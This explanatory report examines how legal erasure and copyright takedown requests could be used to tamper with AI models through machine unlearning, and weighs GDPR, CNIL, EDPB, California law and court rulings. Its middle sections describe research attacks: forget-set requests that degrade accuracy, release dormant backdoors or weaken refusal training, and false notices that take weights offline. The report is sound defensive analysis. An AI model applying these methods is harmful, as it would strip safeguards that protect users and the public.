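# Data erasure rights as a way to tamper with AI model safeguards

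## How could a legal request to erase data change a deployed AI model?

In the European Union, California and elsewhere, people can send an organisation an erasure request, a legal demand to delete the personal data it holds about them. Copyright owners can similarly send a takedown notice, a formal demand that a service remove or block infringing material. Both work well enough for websites and databases, where someone can find the item and delete it. They are harder to apply to AI models, because these are trained on huge collections of text that include personal information and copyrighted works, and the training leaves traces in the model itself. A provider, the company that develops or operates the model, may therefore answer a request by altering a model that the public already uses. Researchers have shown in laboratory experiments that someone acting in bad faith can exploit such alterations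 to damage a model or weaken its protections.

### What training leaves behind

A language model generates text by predicting, one word at a time, what is likely to come next. OpenAI's public explainer, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are largely random. The training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make better predictions more likely, and repeats this across millions of sentences. The weights determine the model's behaviour.

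The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding desirable answers and penalising undesirable ones. GPT-5 is a model, whereas the finished product, ChatGPT, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such systems often include filters for harmful content.

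In a customer database each person has a row, and one command deletes it. A trained model has no such row. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* puts it this way: models "don't store data like a database". The company's explanation of ChatGPT goes further and denies that its models retain copies of their training data at all. That is fair as a description of the format, since nobody could open the weights and find a folder of documents, but it needs a qualification. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that when a model has memorised a piece of training data, the data does sit in the weights in some form. Cooper and colleagues had earlier extracted an entire Harry Potter novel of more than 300 pages, nearly word for word, from the model Llama 3.1 70B. (Researchers in this field usually want a match of about 37 words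 before they count it as evidence of memorisation, because shorter phrases can recur by coincidence.)

What a model holds about most people is much harder to establish than what it holds about Harry Potter. In *Models in the dark*, a review of how European data rights apply to AI models, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may not memorise a given item, and may also generate claims about a person that appeared nowhere in its training data. Measuring the influence of one training item on a model remains an open problem. The French data protection authority, whose guidance they review, accepts that providers generally cannot identify a particular person inside a model today. Deleting the source document from the provider's archive does not help, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

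### Forget set and retain set

A provider can retrain the model without the data, which is very expensive, or block the unwanted text before it reaches the user, which leaves the weights unchanged. It can also attempt machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence the procedure should preserve, which in principle is all the other training data.

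Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, give the standard definition. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, and θ for the weights that come from training on D. The goal is then

Unlearn(θ, F) ≈ Train(D ∖ F)

where D ∖ F means the training data with the forget set taken out. In words, the edited model should be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one that never had the forget set in its training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, object that researchers now use the same word for teaching a model to refuse, for suppressing copyrighted output and for updating facts. A provider's statement that it has "unlearned" someone could therefore describe several quite different operations.

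Under this definition, an erasure request creates a security problem because the requester's files become the forget set, an input to a procedure that rewrites the model's weights. An ordinary user's prompts do not change the weights. Practical methods usually try to push the model away from the forget set while keeping its behaviour on the retain set steady. If a method fails to balance these goals, the resulting changes affect everyone who uses the model.

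### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use of a model. Providers use several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, others may hold, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its *Second Key Update*, calls defence-in-depth. Because the layers are in different places, a change to the model's weights affects them differently.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Effect of changing the main model's weights |
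|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals, such as declining to give out private information | In the model's own weights | Can weaken or remove them |
| Separate classifier that flags harmful prompts or answers | In the weights of a second model | None, unless the provider edits that model too |
| Output filter that blocks certain text from reaching the user | In software outside the weights | None, though it may face answers it was not built to catch |
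| Records of abuse, such as logs of past violations | In ordinary databases | None |

Trained refusals are the safeguard that unlearning could weaken, because they share weights with everything else the model can do. Nothing in the unlearning procedure specifically preserves them unless the provider includes examples of refusals in the retain set. Abuse records may themselves be personal data, so a banned user could ask the provider to delete them without any change to the model. The law determines whether the provider must comply.

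### One request, followed through five steps

An erasure request can change a deployed model only after the provider receives and validates it, locates the data, modifies the model and redeploys it. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot repeats details from a public blog that Clara Weiss, a retired nurse, once kept about her illness. She asks the provider to erase her data and attaches forty posts. A dishonest requester could send a request that looks the same.

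The provider receives the request through a web form or by email. OpenAI offers both, and states that it may decline a request if it has a lawful reason. Weiss gives her name and proves who she is. A dishonest requester needs an identity that the provider will accept, and their own may be enough. In the attack that Li and colleagues study, the attacker acts on the model only through the ordinary request channel.

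At validation, the provider should establish that the posts belong to Weiss, that the law entitles her to erasure, and, through a membership check, that the posts were in the training set. A simple membership check compares hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. It can wrongly reject honest requests, because the hashes no longer match if Weiss has corrected even a typo since the provider collected her blog. Skipping the check is worse, since *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) warns that attacks using data from outside the training set remain practical where providers do not screen for them. A dishonest requester therefore needs either a provider that skips the check or data that really was in the training set, which anyone whose writing was used for training has. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine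 Unlearning*, conclude that membership checks are ineffective when the data was in the training set, because the requester passes them.

Next the provider has to decide what counts as Weiss's data. It might be only the forty posts, or it might also include copies on other sites or a newspaper article that quotes her. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes that existing methods for language models make the requester supply the forget set, and treats this as a security risk because outside material is hard to vet. It proposes that the provider accept only a minimal pointer to the person, such as a name, and work out the forget set itself. This step probably matters most to a dishonest requester, who would like the provider to use the submitted files unchanged. Accepting only names takes away much of the requester's control, but not all of it, because the requester still chooses which names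 to submit.

Many attempts would fail at the modification stage. If the provider adds Weiss's details to an output filter, the weights do not change and there is nothing in them to exploit. The dishonest requester needs a provider that changes the weights, and benefits from knowing how it does so. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first considered an attacker who holds some of the training data and knows the unlearning algorithm, then found that the attack could remain very effective without the data or without full knowledge of the algorithm. Even the paper's more restricted attacker, who cannot see the weights, can measure the model's error on chosen examples. A chat window does not normally show that error, so these experiments do not establish that the attack would work on a commercial chatbot.

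Finally, the provider tests the edited model and replaces the old one with it. The usual tests check whether the requested material is gone and whether general performance has held up. For Weiss, the danger is that the model passes the first test but still retains the material. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests could suggest successful forgetting, while changed questions and strategic prompts indicated otherwise. The dishonest requester hopes for damage that the tests don't cover. Li and colleagues show that a model can pass a check limited to the requested names even if the edit has harmed its knowledge of something else.

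Redeploying the model does not change any models that other companies have already built on the earlier version. Grasshoff and colleagues call such untracked derivatives "models in the dark", and Weiss's details may survive in them. Sabotage through her provider would also leave existing derivatives unchanged, but it would pass into those that developers build afterwards.

### Three aims of misuse

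A competitor or vandal might want to damage the model's general performance. The attacks in *Unlearn and Burn* cut the accuracy of image classifiers to below 10%. An attacker can also damage the model selectively. Li and colleagues found that a language model's internal representations of different people, brands or concepts can overlap, even when the subjects look unrelated. An attacker can therefore request the removal of permitted names to degrade the model's knowledge of a subject that no request mentions, such as a commercial brand or a medical concept.

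Releasing planted behaviour takes more preparation, because the attacker must first get material into the training data. In the typical design that Liu and colleagues describe, some of this material teaches an unwanted behaviour and some cancels its effect, so the trained model looks normal. Later the attacker asks the provider to remove the cancelling material, and the dormant behaviour appears. Better unlearning offers no protection. Even if the provider retrained from scratch, exactly as requested, the new model would learn from the harmful material with nothing to cancel it. Inspecting the request may not help either, because *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports a version in which the data submitted for removal is unaltered.

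The remaining aim is to weaken safeguards. Song, Kim and colleagues, in *Refusal Is Not an Option*, found that seemingly legitimate unlearning requests can make language models less likely to reject harmful instructions. An attacker who wants a model's help with something harmful needs it to remain capable. A provider that monitors only for a drop in accuracy would catch attacks that simply degrade the model, but could easily miss this one.

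### Has it happened?

No real attack of this kind on a deployed model appears to be publicly documented. A few searches of the web, news and research papers in December 2026 found only experiments, but they did not cover AI incident databases, which could list a real attack. The review of known attacks that Li and colleagues published in November 2026 also covers only research studies.

The closest thing to a test on a real service comes from Song and colleagues, who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to raise GPT-4o's harmfulness score by a factor of 2.21. That service lets customers train their own version of a model. The researchers did not submit an erasure request, and this kind of fine-tuning does not change the version the general public uses.

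One plausible explanation for the lack of cases is that there are few targets. An attacker needs a provider that edits weights when outsiders ask, and in 2024 Huang and colleagues described widespread unlearning as something that might still come. Another plausible explanation is that attacks are hard to detect. Li and colleagues observe that a damaged model often keeps answering fluently but incorrectly, and that honest requests can accidentally cause the same damage. A provider that noticed a new gap in its model's knowledge would therefore have little reason to suspect sabotage, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred than it would be for an attack that takes a service offline.

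## What must a provider erase under data protection law?

Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR; European Parliament and Council, 2016) gives people in the European Union a right to have their personal data erased. It does not mention trained models, and Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) point out in *Algorithms that forget* that it offers little clear guidance on how to erase data at all. Regulators have therefore had to work out what AI providers must do to comply. Their answers matter for sabotage because they determine which requests a provider can refuse and whether granting one requires changing the model's weights.

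The duty to erase falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. For a chatbot this is often the provider, though a company that builds a product on someone else's model can also be a controller. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, so a saboteur can use Article 17 only to remove data about a person. A company cannot use it to remove facts about a rival's products.

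### Grounds and exceptions

A person requesting erasure must rely on one of six grounds. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains them in plain language for the public in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The examples here are invented.

| Ground for erasure | Example involving AI |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose | A provider keeps old training files for a product it has abandoned |
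| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies | A volunteer who recorded her voice for a speech model changes her mind |
| The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | A blogger objects to a provider's use of her scraped posts |
| The controller processed the data unlawfully | A provider scraped a patients' forum without a valid legal basis |
| Another law requires erasure | A national statute sets a deletion date for certain records |
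| An online service collected the data from a child | An adult asks a homework app to erase chats from when she was eleven |

Providers that scrape training data from the web seldom rely on consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, notes in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that a scraper has no direct relationship with the people whose data it collects and most probably cannot ask them all. Private developers often rely instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a lawful aim, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and the rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. The most important grounds for erasing scraped data are therefore that the person has objected to its use or that it was processed unlawfully.

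Article 21 of the regulation lets people object at any time to the use of their data, for reasons to do with their own situation. The controller must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Clara Weiss, the retired nurse whose blog a chatbot repeats, would only have to explain why this affects her in particular, for example because her new neighbours are reading about her illness.

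A person can also request erasure on the ground that their data was processed unlawfully, regardless of their own situation. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* gives the example of a company that trains a model without an appropriate legal basis, or without the transparency the GDPR requires. The wording of this ground includes no balancing test, but an individual may struggle to show that the training was unlawful.

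Even with a valid ground, Article 17(3) lets the controller keep data that it needs for any of these purposes:

- exercising freedom of expression and information
- complying with a legal obligation or carrying out a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

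A provider might describe model training as research, but it would struggle to argue that losing forty blog posts seriously impairs that research.

Safety is not a listed exception to erasure, so a provider that wants to keep records of abuse must rely on more general clauses. If a banned user asks it to erase the log of their violations, the provider can reply that it still needs the log to enforce the ban, that this need is a compelling reason to override an objection, and, if a dispute is likely, that it needs the log as evidence for legal claims. The EDPB has given improving threat detection in an information system as an example of a legitimate interest, which supports the argument. The provider could probably keep the log while the need lasts, but not indefinitely.

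### Dataset, weights and outputs

An erasure request to an AI provider could concern the training dataset, the model's weights or the chatbot's output. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, covers all three in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). It says that people's rights apply to training datasets, and to the model itself unless the model is anonymous. It recommends that controllers tell each requester which of the two they have acted on, because deleting data from the dataset may not affect the existing model for some time, if ever.

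For the dataset, the problems resemble those of any large database. The main one is finding the person, because a provider has no general duty to know whose data it holds. If it can show that it is unable to identify someone, it can say so in its reply. The requester may then supply extra information such as a username, a picture or the addresses of web pages. (The CNIL allows the controller to demand proof that the data belongs to the requester only if it has reasonable doubts.)

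A requester may misjudge from a chatbot's output where the data is stored. A chatbot that describes Weiss's illness may have just found her blog through a web search, or in a collection of documents that another company attached to the model. Changing the weights would not help in either case, and in the second she would have to send her request to the other company. The answer may also be a guess that happens to be close to the truth. The CNIL therefore suggests that a developer ask the requester for the prompts that seem to reveal the data, and also run its own set of test prompts.

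### When does a model contain personal data?

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data should itself count as personal data. National authorities had no common position on this. The board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must assess each model separately, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the weights look nothing like the original text.

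Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for any person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface, is insignificant. The likelihood that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it, must also be insignificant. The assessment must cover all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the training data and procedure, how the provider releases the model, what other information could help identify someone, how much time and money that would take, and how the technology is developing.

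This test is demanding, since a model fails if it leaks even one person's data. Some models fail by design, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Other models may fail even with an output filter, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well. If anyone can download the weights, a filter on the provider's website offers little protection. The provider also has to back any claim of anonymity with documentation. The CNIL thinks that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

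If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, even if the provider trained it unlawfully. Regulators can still act against the training, and people keep their rights over any dataset that still contains their data. If the model is not anonymous, those rights extend to the model. A regulator that finds an infringement can order the controller to delete part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The regulator may consider the gravity of the infringement, the risks to people, the amount of data and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. Deleting a model would harm its provider, but a saboteur cannot obtain such an order just by submitting an online form.

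In its opinion, the EDPB mentions machine unlearning as one of the measures a provider can adopt to strengthen its claim of legitimate interest. Others include accepting erasure requests that meet none of the grounds in Article 17, and trying to remove or suppress personal data after training. Some of these measures may be compulsory in particular cases, but the board presents them mainly as voluntary. A provider that adopts them generously lets more people trigger changes to the model than the law requires.

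### Does erasure require retraining?

Juliussen and colleagues give the strictest answer. In a passage that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, they argue that full retraining is the only current unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee. They conclude that a person's demand for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17, and that a controller should retrain the model to comply fully with the GDPR.

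The wording of the regulation gives some support to the view that cost does not excuse a controller from erasing data. Article 17(3) does not list cost among its exceptions, but Article 17(2), on informing others about data that a controller has made public, refers to the cost of implementation, and Article 19, on notifying recipients, makes an exception for disproportionate effort. One could infer that the legislators left cost out of Article 17(3) deliberately.

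The CNIL disagrees. It reasons that the right to erasure is not absolute and in this setting largely follows from the right to object, which already involves weighing each side's reasons. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could do against the provider's freedom to conduct a business, taking into account the computing power, money and staff time that retraining would take and its environmental impact.

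Its two examples suggest when a provider may refuse a request. In the first, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that draws on many public sources and correctly informs users about what certain public figures do. Retraining would be very expensive, so the provider may in principle refuse. The second concerns a model for insurance companies, trained on real claims. A claimant discovers that certain questions make it reveal their financial settlement, so the controller must in principle propose a solution.

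The two positions differ most when the training was unlawful. If a request rests on an objection, the CNIL can point to the "compelling legitimate grounds" in Article 21. If it rests on unlawful processing, Article 17 contains no equivalent phrase, and a provider pleading cost would have to rely on a general principle of proportionality. The EDPB applies that principle to regulators' orders, but these differ from a controller's duty to an individual. The case for mandatory retraining therefore looks stronger against a provider that broke the law in training its model than against one that did not.

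The argument for full retraining also has a technical weakness. Grasshoff and colleagues note that exact unlearning, which can mean retraining only part of a model, also provides a formal guarantee. A provider that has built its model to allow this could meet the same standard of proof with less retraining.

The CNIL expects providers to act, and regards retraining as the most effective remedy. It suggests retraining periodically so that one run can deal with many requests. Controllers normally have one month to reply to a request, and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. If retraining would take longer than this or be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends output filters, provided the controller can show that they are effective and that users cannot get around them. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained,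 since gaps in the answers could reveal who is on the list. It also warns that if unlearning improves, providers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, offers a third view in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, arguing that deleting the source data and excluding it from future training is usually enough. This assumes that the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would reconsider retraining at the next planned update. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this position.

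Weiss's request would fail Kota's last condition if the details come from the weights. It also looks closer to the insurance case than to the public figure's, because the model is leaking a private person's medical history. Under the CNIL's approach, she could probably expect an output filter now and a model trained without her posts later, while under Juliussen and colleagues' reading she could demand the retrained model. Neither interpretation obliges the provider to use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights without fully guaranteeing erasure. A provider that chooses this cheaper method to answer individual requests takes on an avoidable risk of tampering.

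### Telling those who received the data

Article 19 requires a controller that has erased data to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB adds that, depending on the circumstances, the developer of a model may have to notify a company that deploys it. Grasshoff and colleagues explain that what notification involves depends on how users get access to the model.

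A provider that offers its model only as an online service has one copy to update. If it has supplied the weights to selected customers, it must make proportionate efforts to inform them. The CNIL would also have the provider send these customers an updated version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. Model files run to many gigabytes, so sending frequent updates would itself be a burden. If the provider has published the weights, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, taking account of technology and cost. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and Meta has no practical way of reaching them all.

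This duty could spread the effects of a malicious request. If a provider damages its model while removing someone's data and then tells its customers to replace the old version, it passes the damage on to them. Customers who ignore the instruction would keep the undamaged model, but it would still contain the data of everyone who had a genuine reason to want it erased.

### Where the law asks for more than technology can deliver

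Grasshoff and colleagues concluded that providers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements in practice. One obstacle is that a controller has to find out what its model holds about a person before it can answer their request. But under Article 11, it need not collect or process extra information solely to identify someone, and testing a model for one person's data may expose other people's. A controller could therefore refuse nearly every request by claiming that it cannot identify anyone. Grasshoff and colleagues consider this a dangerous loophole if regulators interpret the exemption too broadly.

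Unlearning can also conflict with a provider's other duties. Models tend to perform worse after unlearning, and performance can fall steeply as the provider removes more data. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, and a model that gets worse for some groups of people more than others may breach the GDPR's own principle of fairness. Nobody has settled how far a provider may cite such damage as a reason to refuse an erasure request. This also matters for sabotage, because a provider that suspects a request would harm its model would want a recognised legal ground to refuse it.

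Erasure is also hard to prove, because approximate unlearning can leave traces of the data and there is no standard way to verify that it has worked. Unlearning can even harm the person it should protect, since someone who compares the model's answers before and after the change can, in some experiments, reconstruct the deleted data. Output filters leave no changed weights to compare, but they erase nothing, and researchers have documented ways around them. When a model learns continually, each version builds on the last, so one valid request could require changes to every later version.

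### Sensitive data collected by accident

The EDPB's guidelines on web scraping address one part of this gap. The version of 7 July 2026 is a draft for public consultation and may change. Paragraphs 70 to 77 concern "special categories" of data, such as data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation, which Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing. These paragraphs apply only when a scraper collects such data incidentally, despite having taken measures to avoid it.

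The draft borrows its reasoning from a 2019 judgment about search engines, *GC and Others*. The EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant checking a result after someone complained. The EDPB thinks that similar reasoning can apply to an AI developer if four conditions hold:

- its activity has relevant similarities to a search engine's
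- it did not intend to process the sensitive data
- it could not readily tell whether such data was present, and so could not prevent its collection
- it takes measures within its powers to stop the data from spreading

These measures apply throughout the model's life. The developer must filter out sensitive data before collection and immediately delete any it later identifies in its datasets. In particular, it should delete data if a request gives a "plausible indication" that the data falls within a special category. It should also test the model's resistance to extraction and apply output filters. If sensitive data still appears in an answer, the developer should act immediately, for instance by strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning or an equally effective process. According to the draft, developers cannot currently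 delete personal data from a trained model easily, but unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion.

Weiss's posts about her illness are health data, but her case may fall outside these paragraphs. Article 9 makes an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", and she published the blog herself. (The fact that anyone can read something online does not by itself satisfy this exception; a post about her illness by a former colleague would be different.)

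A "plausible indication" is a much lower standard than proof, which helps honest people who cannot document a diagnosis but also helps dishonest ones. The provider's immediate duty is to delete the material from the dataset. This does not change the deployed model, but the next model will train without that material. If the material included the examples that cancelled a dormant behaviour, deleting it could be enough to release that behaviour. An attacker would need to make those examples look like sensitive data about a real person. This scenario is an inference from the draft and from laboratory results, not a known case.

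### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also gives people a right to deletion, but a narrower one. Section 1798.105 of the state's Civil Code covers personal information that a business collected *from* the consumer, so it applies more clearly to a user's conversations with a chatbot than to a blog that the provider scraped. The act's definition of personal information also excludes much that is publicly available.

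California has legislated on whether a model can contain personal information, while the EU has relied on its regulators' interpretation. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, made clear that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. Like the second half of the EDPB's test, this criterion depends on what the system can produce. AB 1008 did not specify how a business should delete information from such a system. Legal Layer's *How Do You Delete a User From a Model You Already Fine-Tuned?* reports that California commentators think the deletion right extends to the trained model, with full retraining as the reliable method. It also reports that no California court or regulator had yet ordered a company to delete data from a model.

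Unlike Article 17, the California statute has an explicit exception for security. A business may keep information that it reasonably needs to help ensure security and integrity, as long as the information's use is proportionate to that purpose. A provider could invoke this exception to keep a banned user's record. The provider would have more trouble justifying keeping someone's blog posts in a training set, since it would have to show that the posts themselves served a security purpose.

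## Can copyright claims force changes to a model?

Clara Weiss wrote the blog that the chatbot repeats, so she owns the copyright in the text and could also demand its removal under copyright law. Copyright also helps claimants whom data protection law leaves out, because a company can own a copyright and the work can be about anything. An owner can send a takedown notice, which costs almost nothing, or go to court, which is slow and expensive. Courts have begun to issue orders about what a model may contain. However, the long record of abuse involves takedown notices, which have little legal force against a company's own model.

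### How notice and takedown works

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects online services from paying damages for their users' infringements. A host keeps this protection only if, among other conditions, it quickly removes or blocks material after receiving a valid notice. Search engines get similar protection for the links they show.

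The copyright owner, or anyone with authority to act for the owner, can send a notice without involving a court. It must contain:

- a signature and contact details
- the name of the copyrighted work
- the material that allegedly infringes it, with enough information for the host to find it
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner

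The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the copyright owner. Someone who owns a photograph and falsely claims that a critic's article infringes it has not committed perjury under this section.

Hosts tend to remove material before checking whether the copyright claim is valid, because the law makes removal the safe choice. A host that removes the material keeps its immunity, and section 512 also shields it from liability to the user whose file it removed in good faith. If it leaves the material up, it relies on its own legal judgment, and US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, a risk that few individual files justify.

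The user can reply with a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The user must also give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the original notice has sued.

Section 512(f) makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing liable for the resulting damages. The word "knowingly" makes this provision hard to use. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a federal appeals court held that senders of takedown notices must consider fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. But it also held that senders are not liable if they sincerely believe the material is infringing, even if that belief is unreasonable. Successful claims are rare and the sums are small. In *Automattic v. Steiner*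 (2015), a court awarded about $25,000 against a man who had used a false notice to remove a student journalist's post and who never appeared to defend himself.

### Hosted weights and a company's own model

A file of weights on a public model library fits this procedure well because a user uploaded it, it has an address, and the host can disable the download. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a notice about a script that downloaded leaked weights of its LLaMA model, and GitHub took the script down. Meta was claiming copyright in the model itself. A novelist could instead claim that the weights contain a novel, and a host with no way to check might well disable the file. A false notice of this kind could take an open model, or an open safety classifier that other products rely on, offline for two weeks or more. The notice would not alter the weights, and anyone who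 already had a copy could keep using it.

The notice-and-takedown procedure does not work for material inside a company's own model. Section 512(c) protects storage "at the direction of a user", and no user directed the provider to store what the weights retain from training, so the provider gains no immunity by obeying a notice about them. The sender also cannot say where in the weights the work is, and there is no uploader to send a counter-notice. A notice can still be useful as evidence, because a provider that has received one will find it harder to argue later that it did not know about the infringement.

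European law has a similar protection for hosts, but a German court refused to extend it to the outputs of the music generator Suno because they were the company's own content, not information from third parties (PPC Land, 2026).

### Do the weights contain copies?

Two courts answered this question differently within a week in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for Germany's composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. Without searching the web, it returned recognisable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

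LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) defines a copy broadly, as any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive, directly or with technical help. OpenAI objected that its models hold only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that nobody could identify a separate set of data for each song. The court thought this irrelevant, since an MP3 file is still a copy although compression discards part of the sound, and so is a JPEG file that scatters an image's information throughout the file. It did not decide how memorisation works in detail, because simple prompts were enough to make the models output the lyrics.

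Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling a training set, because these serve the analysis. But a copy that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis, so the exception does not apply to it.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty abandoned its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. The judge held that it was not, even if infringing copies were used to make it, because the model "has never consisted of or contained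 a copy" of Getty's works (quoted in Sidley, 2025).

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. In the Munich case, the model reproduced nine texts on request, whereas Getty's case on the model did not depend on showing that it held any picture. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without an actual copy having been made. Cooper's work fits this reading, since it treats memorisation as something to establish for each model and work. The Munich judges said much the same in their later Suno ruling: "Not all models memorize their training data." Wyczik, however, objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court mistook a side effect of training for copying.

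### What the courts ordered

| Case | Finding on the weights | Order | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, November 2025 | They contain copies of nine lyrics | Stop reproducing the lyrics in the models and in outputs; disclose the extent of use and revenue; pay damages, not yet quantified | Pending in August 2026 |
| Getty v Stability AI, November 2025 | They contain no copies | None on copyright, because the claim failed | Getty has permission to appeal |
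| GEMA v Suno, July 2026 | They contain copies of music from six songs | Stop training on the works, storing them in the model, offering that model in Germany and distributing adaptations; disclosure and damages for some of the works | Open to appeal |

Getty won a limited trade mark claim, and the court held Stability responsible for those infringements rather than the users who typed the prompts. Mondaq reports that the judge refused to attach a penal notice, which warns that disobeying a court order can be punished as contempt.

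The order against OpenAI requires a result but lets the company choose the method, and it does not require OpenAI to destroy a model. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI asked for a six-month grace period, but the court refused because GEMA had warned the company a year earlier and OpenAI itself had estimated that training a new model would take six months. The judges were evidently thinking of a replacement model rather than changes to the old one, and they noted that OpenAI could also buy a licence.

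Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that providers may comply through a mixture of output filters, licences and retraining of future versions. Filters could satisfy the part of the order about outputs, but not obviously the part about the models, because the court regards a memorised text as a copy even if retrieving it takes full access to the parameters. Providers might also avoid the ban by moving the model abroad, since Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes it as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. The Suno order closes that gap by also forbidding the company to offer the model in Germany.

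GEMA's evidence against Suno was weaker. Its staff entered the original lyrics, a title and a style, but no melody. One song took 176 identical prompts to produce the disputed output, and another took only four. The court still inferred that the model had memorised the songs, and it also banned copying for training inside the United States. If the ruling survives an appeal, providers could face orders over works that their models reproduce only occasionally.

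Higher courts may change this. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. The EU's Court of Justice is considering memorisation in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, as Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) notes. In a non-binding opinion, an adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

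Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets courts impose a more drastic remedy, the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for both the training sets and the models to be destroyed under this section.

### What Anthropic had to destroy

Anthropic's settlement with book authors, worth at least $1.5 billion, required the company to destroy pirated files but not to destroy or retrain any model. The files were those it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies derived from them. Anthropic had to destroy them within 30 days after final judgment, except for anything it was legally required to preserve.

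Despite its size, the settlement sets no precedent for making a provider alter a model's weights, because the authors' remaining claim was about the pirated files. In June 2025 the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated ones to keep in a library was not. As PPC Land notes, the case also didn't involve reproductions of the books in the model's outputs, which is why the Munich court could distinguish the case from Suno's.

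### The record of false notices

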